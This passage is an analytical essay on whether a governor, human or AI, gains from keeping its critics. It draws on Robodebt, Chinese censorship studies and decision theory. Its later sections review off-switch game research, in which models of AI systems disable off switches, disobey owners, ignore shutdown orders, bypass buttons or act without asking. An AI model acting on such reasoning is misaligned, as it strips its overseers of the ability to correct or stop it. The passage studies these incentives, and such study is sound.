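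Speaking up also became harder with time. When Renee Leon, the new head of Human Services, asked in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, the department's chief lawyer assured her that it was. The Commission noted that an honest answer would have raised the question of why the lawyer had not given the same answer in 2017.

### Complaints treated as bad publicity

In the weeks before Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. It received many complaints from recipients, welfare groups and its own staff. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had told her superiors in early 2016 that the process did not collect enough information to establish a debt. She wrote to Campbell in January 2017. The same day, Campbell emailed staff, blaming misrepresentations in the media and wrongly assuring them that the department had not changed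 how it assessed income.

The complaints had some effect. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, made the system easier to use and required a staff member to step in before the computer applied an average. For six months, the department also stopped applying averages to people who had received a first letter but not finished the review. But Tudge kept the averaging method, and recipients still had to disprove their debts.

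When recipients complained in the press, Tudge's office also used information about them to respond to their stories. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power that discouraged others from criticizing the scheme. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people with alleged debts had died by suicide and that their families thought the scheme had contributed, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

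Parliament could embarrass ministers but not stop them. The opposition attacked the scheme and a Senate committee held an inquiry into it in 2017, but the government kept it going and won re-election in May 2019.

### What the Ombudsman was told

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies and can recommend changes but not order them. The office began examining Robodebt in January 2017 and asked, among other things, whether the scheme was lawful. The Department of Social Services already had advice on that question from its lawyers, written in 2014. Officials asked one of the same lawyers for new advice, in which the lawyer defended averaging as a "last resort", and at first sent the Ombudsman only the new advice.

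Human Services had meanwhile given the Ombudsman the paper that Morrison signed, which referred to changing the law. When the Ombudsman asked about this, Social Services supplied both pieces of advice and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the process to address the lawyers' concerns. The head of Social Services, who had not seen the 2014 advice and did not check, also signed a letter stating that the scheme was lawful.

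The Ombudsman had the crucial document but relied heavily on the department's assurance. The investigation might have stopped the scheme, but it ended up protecting it, because both departments then cited the published report as evidence that the scheme was lawful.

Something similar happened two years later, when the Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. In March 2019 Leon told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he took the section out. Two weeks later government lawyers sent her a draft opinion that suggested otherwise, and she did not correct what she had told him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a deputy secretary of Social Services acted corruptly in misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the commission did not refer her for prosecution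 because there was not enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

### A tribunal that decided one case at a time

Unlike the Ombudsman, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could overturn a debt. Between 2016 and 2022, its first-level members made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances.

One of the 431 came from Terry Carney, a law professor, in March 2017. He sent the department questions of law and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written reply skipped two of his questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds for appeal, but the department kept using averages for everyone else. The official in charge of appeals later admitted that she had never read the ruling (*Official never read key robodebt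 ruling*, The New Daily, 2023).

Accepting a loss suited the department better than appealing, because first-level hearings are private and the tribunal did not publish those decisions, but it usually published decisions made on appeal. Kyrou quotes an internal recommendation from May 2018 not to challenge one ruling, because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department did not mention the adverse rulings in later cases, so later recipients and tribunal members would not necessarily know about them. It could also correctly say that some members had accepted averaging.

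The average demand was about $4,070, so giving up the debts in all 431 cases would have cost roughly $1.8 million, about a thousandth of what the government was claiming. The department had far more to lose from the claims that might follow, as did the Chinese city that refused to refund one retired worker's insurance.

Another body, the Administrative Review Council, might have noticed the pattern in the rulings, because its job was to monitor this whole area of law. But the government had stopped funding it in the same budget that launched the scheme.

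### The cases that ended it

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later the department recalculated it. The Royal Commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. The government took the same approach when Deanna Amato brought a second case in June.

But to prepare a defense, the government had to ask its lawyers the question that officials had been avoiding. In March they advised that Masterton had good prospects of winning. Human Services took five months to brief the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such matters. His opinion arrived on September 24. In October another lawyer advised that the government had no properly arguable defense against Amato. The minister then in charge, Stuart Robert, ordered an end to the practice on November 8 and announced the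 decision on November 19. Later that month the government agreed to court orders in Amato's favor.

In 2019 the lawyers reached much the same conclusion as in 2014, but the government now had to answer an opponent in public, before a judge whose ruling would affect every debt based on averaging.

A class action began on the day of Robert's announcement, and it was harder to end by settling with one person. Under Australian law, a court must approve any class action settlement, and the judge has to consider whether the terms are fair to the whole group. A class action also needs funding. The law firm Gordon Legal took this one on a no-win-no-fee basis, and the judge thought outside funding was unlikely to have been available, according to Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*.

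### Repayment and compensation

The government had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 people. In November 2020 it agreed to repay the money and to pay another $112 million in a settlement that the court approved the following June. The opposition promised a public inquiry if it won power, and after the 2022 election it set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The scheme had already closed in 2020, but the change of government exposed how it had survived.

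The inquiry helped the victims by releasing thousands of documents, many of which their lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the settlement in June 2026. People can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, due by February 2027, or have their losses assessed individually. The settlement also covers, for the first time, people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

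### Advice, individual rulings and general rulings

The Ombudsman, the welfare groups and the departments' own lawyers could only advise, so officials could mislead them, ignore them or leave their work in draft. The tribunal could bind the department, but only in private and one case at a time, so the government could comply in one case and repeat the mistake in the next. The Federal Court could make a public ruling that covered the whole scheme.

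Later reforms are meant to give the weaker critics some of the court's advantages. The tribunal's successor must publish decisions with significant implications for policy and can compel a department to attend. A senior panel can issue guidance that most members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou was confident that these and other changes would prevent a repeat, though he conceded that a department could still avoid a ruling by offering to settle. The Royal Commission also recommended that legal advice go to Cabinet with the proposal it concerns, and that officials finish draft advice within three months or record why they have not.

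Robodebt is only indirect evidence about how an AI would govern. The computer did little more than divide and subtract, and people decided to ignore the critics. Several of the people who made that decision seem to have been protecting careers or reputations, which an AI might not have. Automation mattered mostly because it let the department send huge numbers of demands without the compliance officers who used to check them.

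The savings target is more relevant, because an AI could easily be given the same one. The result seems at first to support the argument that a rational governor would listen to its critics. The critics were right, and the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved $406 million but cost $971 million to run and unwind. Ministers would have avoided much of that expense by abandoning the scheme in early 2017.

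But the scheme lost money partly because the courts could make the government repay what it had collected. Without the courts, the government would have kept that $751 million, and the scheme might have looked like a success by its own financial measure. A governor with the same target and no court able to overrule it would have had much less reason to regard the false debts as a mistake.

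## Chinese censorship and what silence costs the censor

Australian officials had to make an effort to avoid hearing that Robodebt was unlawful. A ruler whose critics are afraid may instead want to know what is going wrong but find that nobody will tell him. In late 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in another city. A crowd had cheered him in the same square in 1968, and Party officials had assembled this one too. But people jeered. Video of the speech shows his shock, and he was dead within four days.

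### The dictator's dilemma

The more a ruler punishes criticism, the less the ruler learns about what people think and what is going wrong. Ronald Wintrobe, who studied the political economy of dictatorship, named this problem the dictator's dilemma in 1998. He concluded that greater power gives a dictator more reason to be afraid.

In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) accept the premise of the dilemma but not always its conclusion. In their model, people always cheer a popular ruler and sometimes cheer an unpopular one out of fear. Let p be the chance that the ruler is popular, and q the chance that people cheer him if he is not. When he hears cheering, the chance that he is popular is p / (p + (1 − p)q). Suppose p is 40 percent. In a mild regime where q is 10 percent, cheering raises that chance to 87 percent. In a harsh regime where q is 90 percent,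 the chance rises only to 43 percent, so he learns almost nothing from the crowd.

The ruler must then decide whether to call out the security forces. If he does, he may pay to stop a threat that does not exist, and if he doesn't, he may lose power. His opponents hear the same cheering and must decide whether to challenge him. In a mild regime, they believe the cheering is sincere and stay home. In a moderately repressive one, the ruler may gamble that it is sincere while his opponents gamble that it is not. Ceaușescu lost such a gamble. In a very repressive regime, mobilizing the security forces costs so little that the ruler does it every time.

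Very repressive rulers are a problem for the argument that rulers need critics. They know the least about public opinion, but they can stay in power without that knowledge because force works on loyal and disloyal people alike.

A ruler who wants more than survival still needs accurate reports. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models a dictator who sets a target, such as a grain harvest, and relies on advisers to tell him how far behind the country is. The simplest version is

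dv = α(−v + e) dt + σ dW

Here v is the real gap between the result and the plan, e is the part the advisers hide, and α measures how strongly the dictator responds. The last term stands for bad weather and other accidents. The dictator sees only v − e, and he stops correcting once v − e reaches zero. If the harvest is 20 million tons short and his advisers hide 15 million, he acts on a shortfall of 5 million. After he makes up those 5 million tons, the country is still 15 million short.

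Putkaradze mostly assumes that the advisers' lies never shrink, because an adviser who started telling the truth would have to explain why things had apparently gotten worse overnight. Under this assumption, the dictator governs effectively for a few months to a year. Conditions then decline for many years while the dictator believes the government is doing a reasonable job. Putkaradze matched the model to Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940, but one series of harvests is modest support. The decline also depends heavily on the assumption that lies never shrink, since the system was more stable when Putkaradze let advisers become more honest at times.

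### What Chinese censors removed

A ruler might avoid the dilemma by letting people criticize but not organize. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found evidence that China was doing this. In the first half of 2011, they downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could read them, then kept checking which ones had disappeared. They collected 3.67 million posts on 85 topics and analyzed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed about 13 percent of all posts, usually within a day.

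King and colleagues tested whether the censors mainly wanted to protect the government's image, in which case they would have deleted criticism and left praise. They identified the events behind 87 sudden bursts of discussion. During bursts about protests, people who had organized protests before, or nationalist feeling that had led to protests, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During bursts about government policies and other news, it was slightly lower.

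Criticizing or supporting the state made no measurable difference to a post's chance of removal. Censors removed about 80 percent of both critical and supportive posts about the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in the city of Fuzhou, but only about 10 percent of posts about the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices. They left up a post that called a city government shameless and greedy and said its officials all had mistresses, but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's treatment of people who lost their homes.

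Downloading published posts does not reveal which posts software blocked before publication. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore had assistants write 1,200 posts for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* and submitted them to 100 sites between April and July 2013. They randomly assigned posts for and against the government to different accounts. They also set up their own social media site so that they could ask the software company's support staff how to censor it.

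Writing about a protest or a similar event raised a post's chance of being censored by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or opposed the government again made no clear difference. King and colleagues also followed 82,280 posts about President Xi Jinping's visit to a steamed bun shop in December 2013. Censors removed 18 percent of the posts that criticized him and 14 percent of those that supported him, a difference that could be due to chance.

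The software was much less discriminating than the human censors. It held 40 percent of the experimental posts for review, and 63 percent of those never appeared. It was slightly more likely to hold posts that favored the government, apparently because people who praised the campaign against corruption often used the word "corruption".

The censors removed criticism of themselves at a high rate throughout the 2011 study. The public could therefore give the government less feedback on censorship than on any other policy.

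Neither study could measure what people had decided not to write. Other evidence suggests that the censors tolerated less criticism than these studies imply, or that they have become less tolerant since. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites a competing 2014 finding that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. AINews' *Leaked Dataset Reveals China Is Using AI to Scale Online Censorship* describes more than 133,000 labeled examples for a language model that looks for sensitive posts, on topics including pollution, rural poverty and satire about current leaders.

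Censorship also reaches private messages. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that a user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, which never arrived. Another user tried the same phrase, and it didn't arrive either. Two users' reports don't establish a general policy, but the joke failed to arrive even though it was unlikely to start a protest. The pattern that King and colleagues found may therefore describe 2011 to 2013 better than China today.

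### Information without opposition

King and colleagues suggested that tolerating criticism helps leaders stay in power. The central government can use angry posts about corrupt or incompetent local officials to decide whom to replace, and replacing them makes the system look responsive. Petitions can serve the same purpose. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, also points to opinion polls that only officials may read. He explains that such governments want to know what the public thinks without letting the public find out too.

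Under this arrangement, a ruler who reads complaints in private learns from his critics without having to answer them or risk losing office to them. The government can learn even from posts it deletes, because human censors generally read a post before removing it. If accuracy is the only reason to keep critics, an optimizing governor could abolish the opposition and still collect complaints.

But some information exists only after people compare notes. In 2011 censors removed posts from Jiangsu province about children with lead poisoning. The writers blamed battery factories and reported that hospitals would not release the test results. Villagers had gone to a factory together to demand answers. A parent alone may have no idea why their child is sick, but several parents can make a good guess once they discover that they all live near the same factory. A government analyst with access to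 every complaint could notice this pattern only if the parents had already thought to complain about lead.

The usual objection to gathering information without allowing opposition is that frightened people stop being honest even in private. Anyone who complains privately to the government identifies themselves to the audience most able to punish them. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that in a repressive country neither the ruler nor his opponents can trust opinion polls or even conversations with old acquaintances.

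How much honesty a ruler loses depends on what he punishes. If people knew that complaining about a road was safe and only organizing was dangerous, they would have little reason to keep quiet about roads. But King and colleagues found that Chinese websites were often unsure what the government required. They thought the vagueness might be partly deliberate, since people are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden. A government that uses vagueness this way will also lose some of the harmless complaints it wants to read.

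### Training a censor on censored speech

The political scientist Eddie Yang has studied whether artificial intelligence can get around the dilemma. Software that detects forbidden posts is trained on earlier posts, so it has few examples to learn from if people have stopped writing what they think.

Farrell describes the experiment in a 2023 version of Yang's paper. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. He found that AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier censorship and repression increased, and that the loss was larger in a crisis. According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, people reveal their true preferences in a crisis, so the software encounters opinions it has rarely processed just when the government most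 wants to suppress them.

Training the model on many more censored posts barely improved its accuracy, while adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which the Chinese government does not censor, improved it significantly. A later version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reaches the same conclusions. A government can therefore censor its own people and still learn from uncensored speech elsewhere.

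A commenter on Farrell's article recalled an old joke in which communism takes over the world but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist to find out what things cost. A world government would have no such outside source of information unless it deliberately kept one. Even now, foreign speech is an imperfect substitute for domestic speech because, as Law points out, people inside China use slang and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms.

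Yang measured how well AI finds forbidden posts, not how well a government understands its people or runs its hospitals. His result shows that repression makes further repression harder, but it is only indirect evidence that repression makes policy worse. Still, a government that used AI to gauge public opinion would have to rely on much of the same text.

That text can also mislead a model. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning by the words that appear near it, on the censored encyclopedia Baidu Baike and on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets of embeddings linked words such as "democracy" to very different adjectives. A ruler who used the Baidu model to learn what people thought of democracy would get an answer partly shaped by his own censorship.

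### False alarms and missed threats

Software that looks for dangerous people needs a threshold above which it flags someone. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that this forces a ruler to choose between two kinds of error. A low threshold catches more real opponents but harms innocent people, who then have a grievance. Raising it harms fewer innocent people but misses more threats.

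There are many false alarms because real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. The table extends their example to more accurate systems, assuming that each system misclassifies threats and everyone else at the same rate.

| Accuracy | Threats caught | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 |
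| 99.9% | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| 99.99% | about 10 | about 100 |

A hundredfold cut in the error rate would leave the police with about 110 people to investigate instead of about 10,000, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in claiming that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Their better argument is that accuracy may not keep improving, because once people know what the system looks for, they change their behavior, for example by inventing new slang or leaving their phones at home.

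Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. From early in the pandemic, an app gave people a green, yellow or red code that determined whether they could travel or enter public places. The codes sometimes sent people into quarantine by mistake, and there was no workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, protests against lockdowns broke out in several cities. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. On December 7, the government announced its largest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. The authorities then detained or pressured some of the protesters.

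Anastasopoulos and Lian call such sudden swings "threshold whiplash". Classification errors probably explain only part of this one. The lockdowns made people angry whether or not the app gave them the right color, and the economy was under strain. Officials also stressed that the latest variant was weaker. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that the protest movement had been growing for months despite heavy censorship and surveillance, so the government probably had plenty of evidence that people were unhappy.

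If so, the November protests added mostly pressure, as the threat of defeat in the House of Lords did for the British bill on deaths in custody. The Chinese government then removed the cause of the complaint and punished some of the people who had complained. A ruler can correct an error this way without making it safer for people to point out others.

In Iran, AI cameras watched for women who broke the dress code, but the largest protests since 1979 still broke out in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded thirty thousand. The regime had enough force to outlast an uprising it had failed to prevent, much like the most repressive ruler in Gehlbach and colleagues' model.

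### Whether better models remove the limit

In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) argued that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not alone solve the problem. More capable models probably reduce one part of it. Large language models are usually trained on text from many countries, so their training data may already include the uncensored foreign examples that helped in Yang's experiment. They can also infer the meaning of an unfamiliar euphemism from context, which the keyword filters of 2013 could not do.

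But capable models can still absorb propaganda. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* describes research, co-led by Yang, in which adding a small amount of news scripted by the Chinese state changed how models answered political questions.

A model can't read an opinion that nobody has expressed, but it might infer discontent from behavior, such as people withdrawing their savings or avoiding a clinic. Like the baker's falling sales, this would show that something was wrong but not necessarily what. As people learned which behavior the government watched, some would hide that as well.

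Other uses of AI depend much less on what people are willing to say. Facial recognition, for example, works on people who stay silent. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control* reports that local governments in areas with more unrest buy more facial recognition technology, which economists argue in the study entrenches the regime. The police still have to make the arrests, and they may refuse. A governor that could also automate enforcement would be less exposed to that risk, and could stay in power with even less knowledge of what people thought.

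A governor that wanted to run good hospitals would still need patients to report bad ones. The easiest way to get honest reports might be to promise not to punish complaints and keep that promise long enough for patients to believe it. The governor could do this and still ban patients from publishing their complaints, meeting one another or running for office.

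## When a rational governor would keep its critics

Even an honest complaint can be very valuable to a governor or worthless, depending mostly on how sure the governor already is and whether it may ignore the complaint. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can quantify that value.

### Why free information never hurts

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should bet on a horse using all our evidence and not just part of it. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that someone who can make a free observation before choosing should expect to do at least as well as someone who chooses without it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

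The proof compares expected utilities. An act's expected utility is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a governor must choose an act and can first read a report with several possible findings. For each act j and finding k, let f(j, k) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected utility of j given k.

A governor that skips the report has to choose one act for every finding. The best it can expect is the largest total that any single act achieves:

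max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)]

A governor that reads the report can choose the best act for each finding, so it can expect

sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)]

A governor can expect to do at least as well by reading a critic's report as by skipping it, because it can still make the choice it would have made without reading. Reading does better unless the same choice is best whatever the finding, in which case the report could not change the decision and is worth nothing.

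Good assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility and revises beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a machine may do neither. If it gives extra weight to the worst outcome, it may refuse free information because evidence is sometimes misleading. A machine that merely suspects it might revise its beliefs wrongly can also have reason to refuse. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes further and calls Good's general conclusion clearly false.

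For a governor, the theorem's most doubtful assumption is that information is free, meaning that it costs no money and that receiving it does not change what the governor can do, how well its policies work or what it wants. A private memo to a minister roughly meets this condition, but an opposition leader's speech does not, because voters hear it too. The theorem therefore gives more support to reading complaints in private, as China's government does, than to tolerating an opposition.

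### What a critic is worth

Suppose a governor is considering a policy worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it is good. If the governor adopts the policy without advice, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A perfect critic, who objected to every bad policy and no good one, would raise this to 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the governor would drop the policy if it was bad and get zero instead of −20.

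Real critics make mistakes. Suppose one objects to 80 percent of bad policies but also to 10 percent of good ones. A governor that drops every policy this critic objects to can expect a gain of 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.1. Without the critic it could expect a gain of 1, so the critic adds 4.1, about four times what the governor could expect to gain alone.

The table keeps the same critic and changes only the governor's confidence that the policy is good.

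| Confidence | Acts without the critic | Always obeys the critic | Listens, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| 90% | 7.00 | 7.70 | 7.70 |
| 99% | 9.70 | 8.87 | 9.70 |

When the governor is 99 percent confident in its policies, most objections are false alarms. Out of 1,000 policies, it expects 990 to be good and 10 to be bad. The critic will object to 99 of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones. Abandoning all 107 policies would avoid losses of 160 but give up gains of 990, so the governor does better to go ahead every time. With these numbers, the governor stops heeding objections once its confidence passes about 94 percent. Above that level, the critic cannot change any decision, and the governor will remove the critic if keeping one has any drawback.

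When the governor is 99 percent confident that a policy is good, a better critic, who objected to just 1 percent of good policies, would still be worth hearing but would add only 0.06, and even a perfect critic would add only 0.2.

A governor whose confidence is justified loses little by dropping its critics. This weakens the argument that a more capable governor would value critics more, because although it could make better use of their criticism, it would also make fewer mistakes for them to find.

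A governor with unjustified confidence loses a lot without knowing it. Suppose only 70 percent of its policies are good but it believes 99 percent are. It then loses 4.1 per policy by ignoring the critic, but calculates that it loses nothing. Good's theorem does not prevent this loss, because it measures the value of information by the governor's existing beliefs. Israeli intelligence was in a similar position in 2023, when officers who were sure that Hamas was deterred had little reason to act on their internal critic's warnings.

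### The off-switch game

The table also shows that a governor with 99 percent confidence loses nothing by listening to a critic but loses 0.83 by obeying one. Good's theorem gives a governor a reason to hear critics but no reason to let them overrule it in the way that the House of Lords and the Australian courts could overrule ministers.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would prefer to let a person overrule it. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, where U may be positive or negative. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows U.

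The robot moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the person, or switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait, in which case the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's choice | If the person would switch it off | If the person would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

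A rational person lets the robot proceed only when the action would do no harm. By waiting, the robot therefore gets U when U is positive and zero when it is negative. If the robot acted at once, it would also get the negative values, and if it switched itself off, it would give up the positive ones. Waiting is never worse than either option, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could turn out either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to the theorem on the value of information.

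Neth works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If it asks her first, there is a 60 percent chance that she will approve, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, the assistant is 90 percent sure she will like the hotel, and booking is worth 40 while asking is worth 40.5. Asking is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

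If the robot is certain of U, it will wait only if it is sure the person will decide correctly. Otherwise it has a reason to disable the switch. Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose a useful action to propose.

### When the people in charge make mistakes

Alice is a perfect critic, so obeying her and learning from her come to the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who sometimes choose wrongly. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

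Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the robot proceed, and π′ measures how quickly π rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains from waiting when it is unsure and the person can tell good actions from bad ones, but it loses when it strongly favors one choice and the person often overrules it. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

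A small rate of human error can end deference. Neth calculates that if Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2 percent of the time, an assistant that is 90 percent sure about the hotel will book it without asking her. She might mishear the question or be unsure what she wants. The assistant would still not mind hearing her opinion, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied machines that infer people's preferences from their choices. They proved that when people reason imperfectly, such a machine will stay under their supervision only if it keeps track of how unsure it is about those preferences. They also showed that people can look less rational than they are, because someone forced to choose between two options they cannot compare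 may choose differently each time. A governor could likewise mistake a public torn over a hard question for one whose opinions are mostly noise.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that infers what its owner wants from a long series of orders. If the owner sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the owner's wishes does better than one that always obeys. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders it would have chosen itself. It eventually gained more by disobeying when the owner's judgment was worse.

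### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that even a perfectly rational person should not always have the final word.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two its code will work on. Old code does little harm on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. The best joint plan is for the AI to run old code without asking and to ask before running new code. This plan has an average payoff of 1.75, compared with 1 if the AI always asks.

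Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. For a governor, this is a reason to collect what critics know and keep the decision for itself. But the proof assumes that both sides want the same thing, and citizens may doubt that their governor wants what they want.

Asking critics is also of little use if they don't know what to worry about. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that notices a shelf bracket is about to give way. Taking an item from the shelf would bring an expected loss of 840. The operator cannot see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of danger and expects an average gain of 49, so she would approve. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, so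 the robot goes ahead without asking.

If she took the question itself as a warning, she would stop the robot. Asking would then be worthwhile if the robot thought there was more than about a 12 percent chance that she cared that much about safety. Likewise, a government that consults the public without revealing its engineers' fears may get approval for a plan the public would otherwise have rejected.

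### Mistakes in what the machine was told to want

In the off-switch game, the robot may be unsure what the person wants, but its model of what they might want is correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen when a programmer makes a mistake in that model. In the example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the AI values the risky action at 2 or 54.

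The faulty AI prefers the risky action whatever θ is. It might learn something about θ from an order to shut down, but nothing it could learn would change its choice, so it ignores the order. In Good's terms, the order is information without value. In 5 percent of cases, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and each of these cases brings a loss of 50. The average loss is therefore 2.5, more than the 2 that the AI can gain at best.

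Carey found that the person could raise their expected gain to 0.9 by building the AI to obey shutdown orders regardless of what it believed. But this protection failed if the AI could bypass the button, because it still had no incentive to keep the button working.

An incomplete model of what people want can do similar damage. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose model of their owner lacked some of what the owner cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose model included irrelevant factors were more obedient and still did well. A town's traffic system that could not represent children crossing the road might treat their parents' objections as mistakes.

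As a partial remedy, Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders and check whether they fit its model. If they did not, the robot kept obeying. This helped the robots that lacked information. A governor that followed the same rule would have to accept that criticism it finds puzzling may reflect its own ignorance.

### When the machine has learned enough

A machine that defers because it is unsure will have less reason to defer as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the off switch. If it had other ways to learn this, it might disable the switch, find out what the person wants and then decide for itself. A machine that expected to learn more by watching people could therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off even while it was still unsure.

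Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a dispute between Russell's research center at Berkeley and MIRI, the organization of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The post gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about which color that is.

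Defenders of Russell's approach can reply that a machine that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs supervision. This reply is good if the machine's way of learning leads to the right answer. MIRI's side doubts that anyone knows how to specify such a method, and wants people to be able to stop the machine because its final answer may be wrong. The paperclip AI would listen to critics of its color scheme until it had settled on a color, but it would never have a reason to listen to people who objected to making paperclips.

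### Critics of the objective

We can apply the same numbers to the town council whose retimed traffic lights would shorten car journeys but make it harder for children to cross the road. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the town would welcome the change, which would make it worth +10 to the town, and a 30 percent chance that the town cares more about the children, which would make it worth −20. Parents will protest 80 percent of the time if the town cares more about the children, and 10 percent of the time if it does not.

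In the original example, the council wants what the town wants but is unsure what that is. The parents' protest is evidence about the council's objective, and being able to hear it is worth 4.1. A council that wants only shorter journeys values the change at +10 in either case, so the same protest cannot improve its decision. If it had to obey the parents, its expected score would fall from 10 to 6.9. Only the unsure council therefore has a reason to keep its critics.

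Knowing more does not make a critic more useful to the council that cares only about journeys. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that when two parties have different values, one can know more than the other and still not be worth deferring to. The critic's knowledge may even make her more of a threat, because she can make a better case to the voters.

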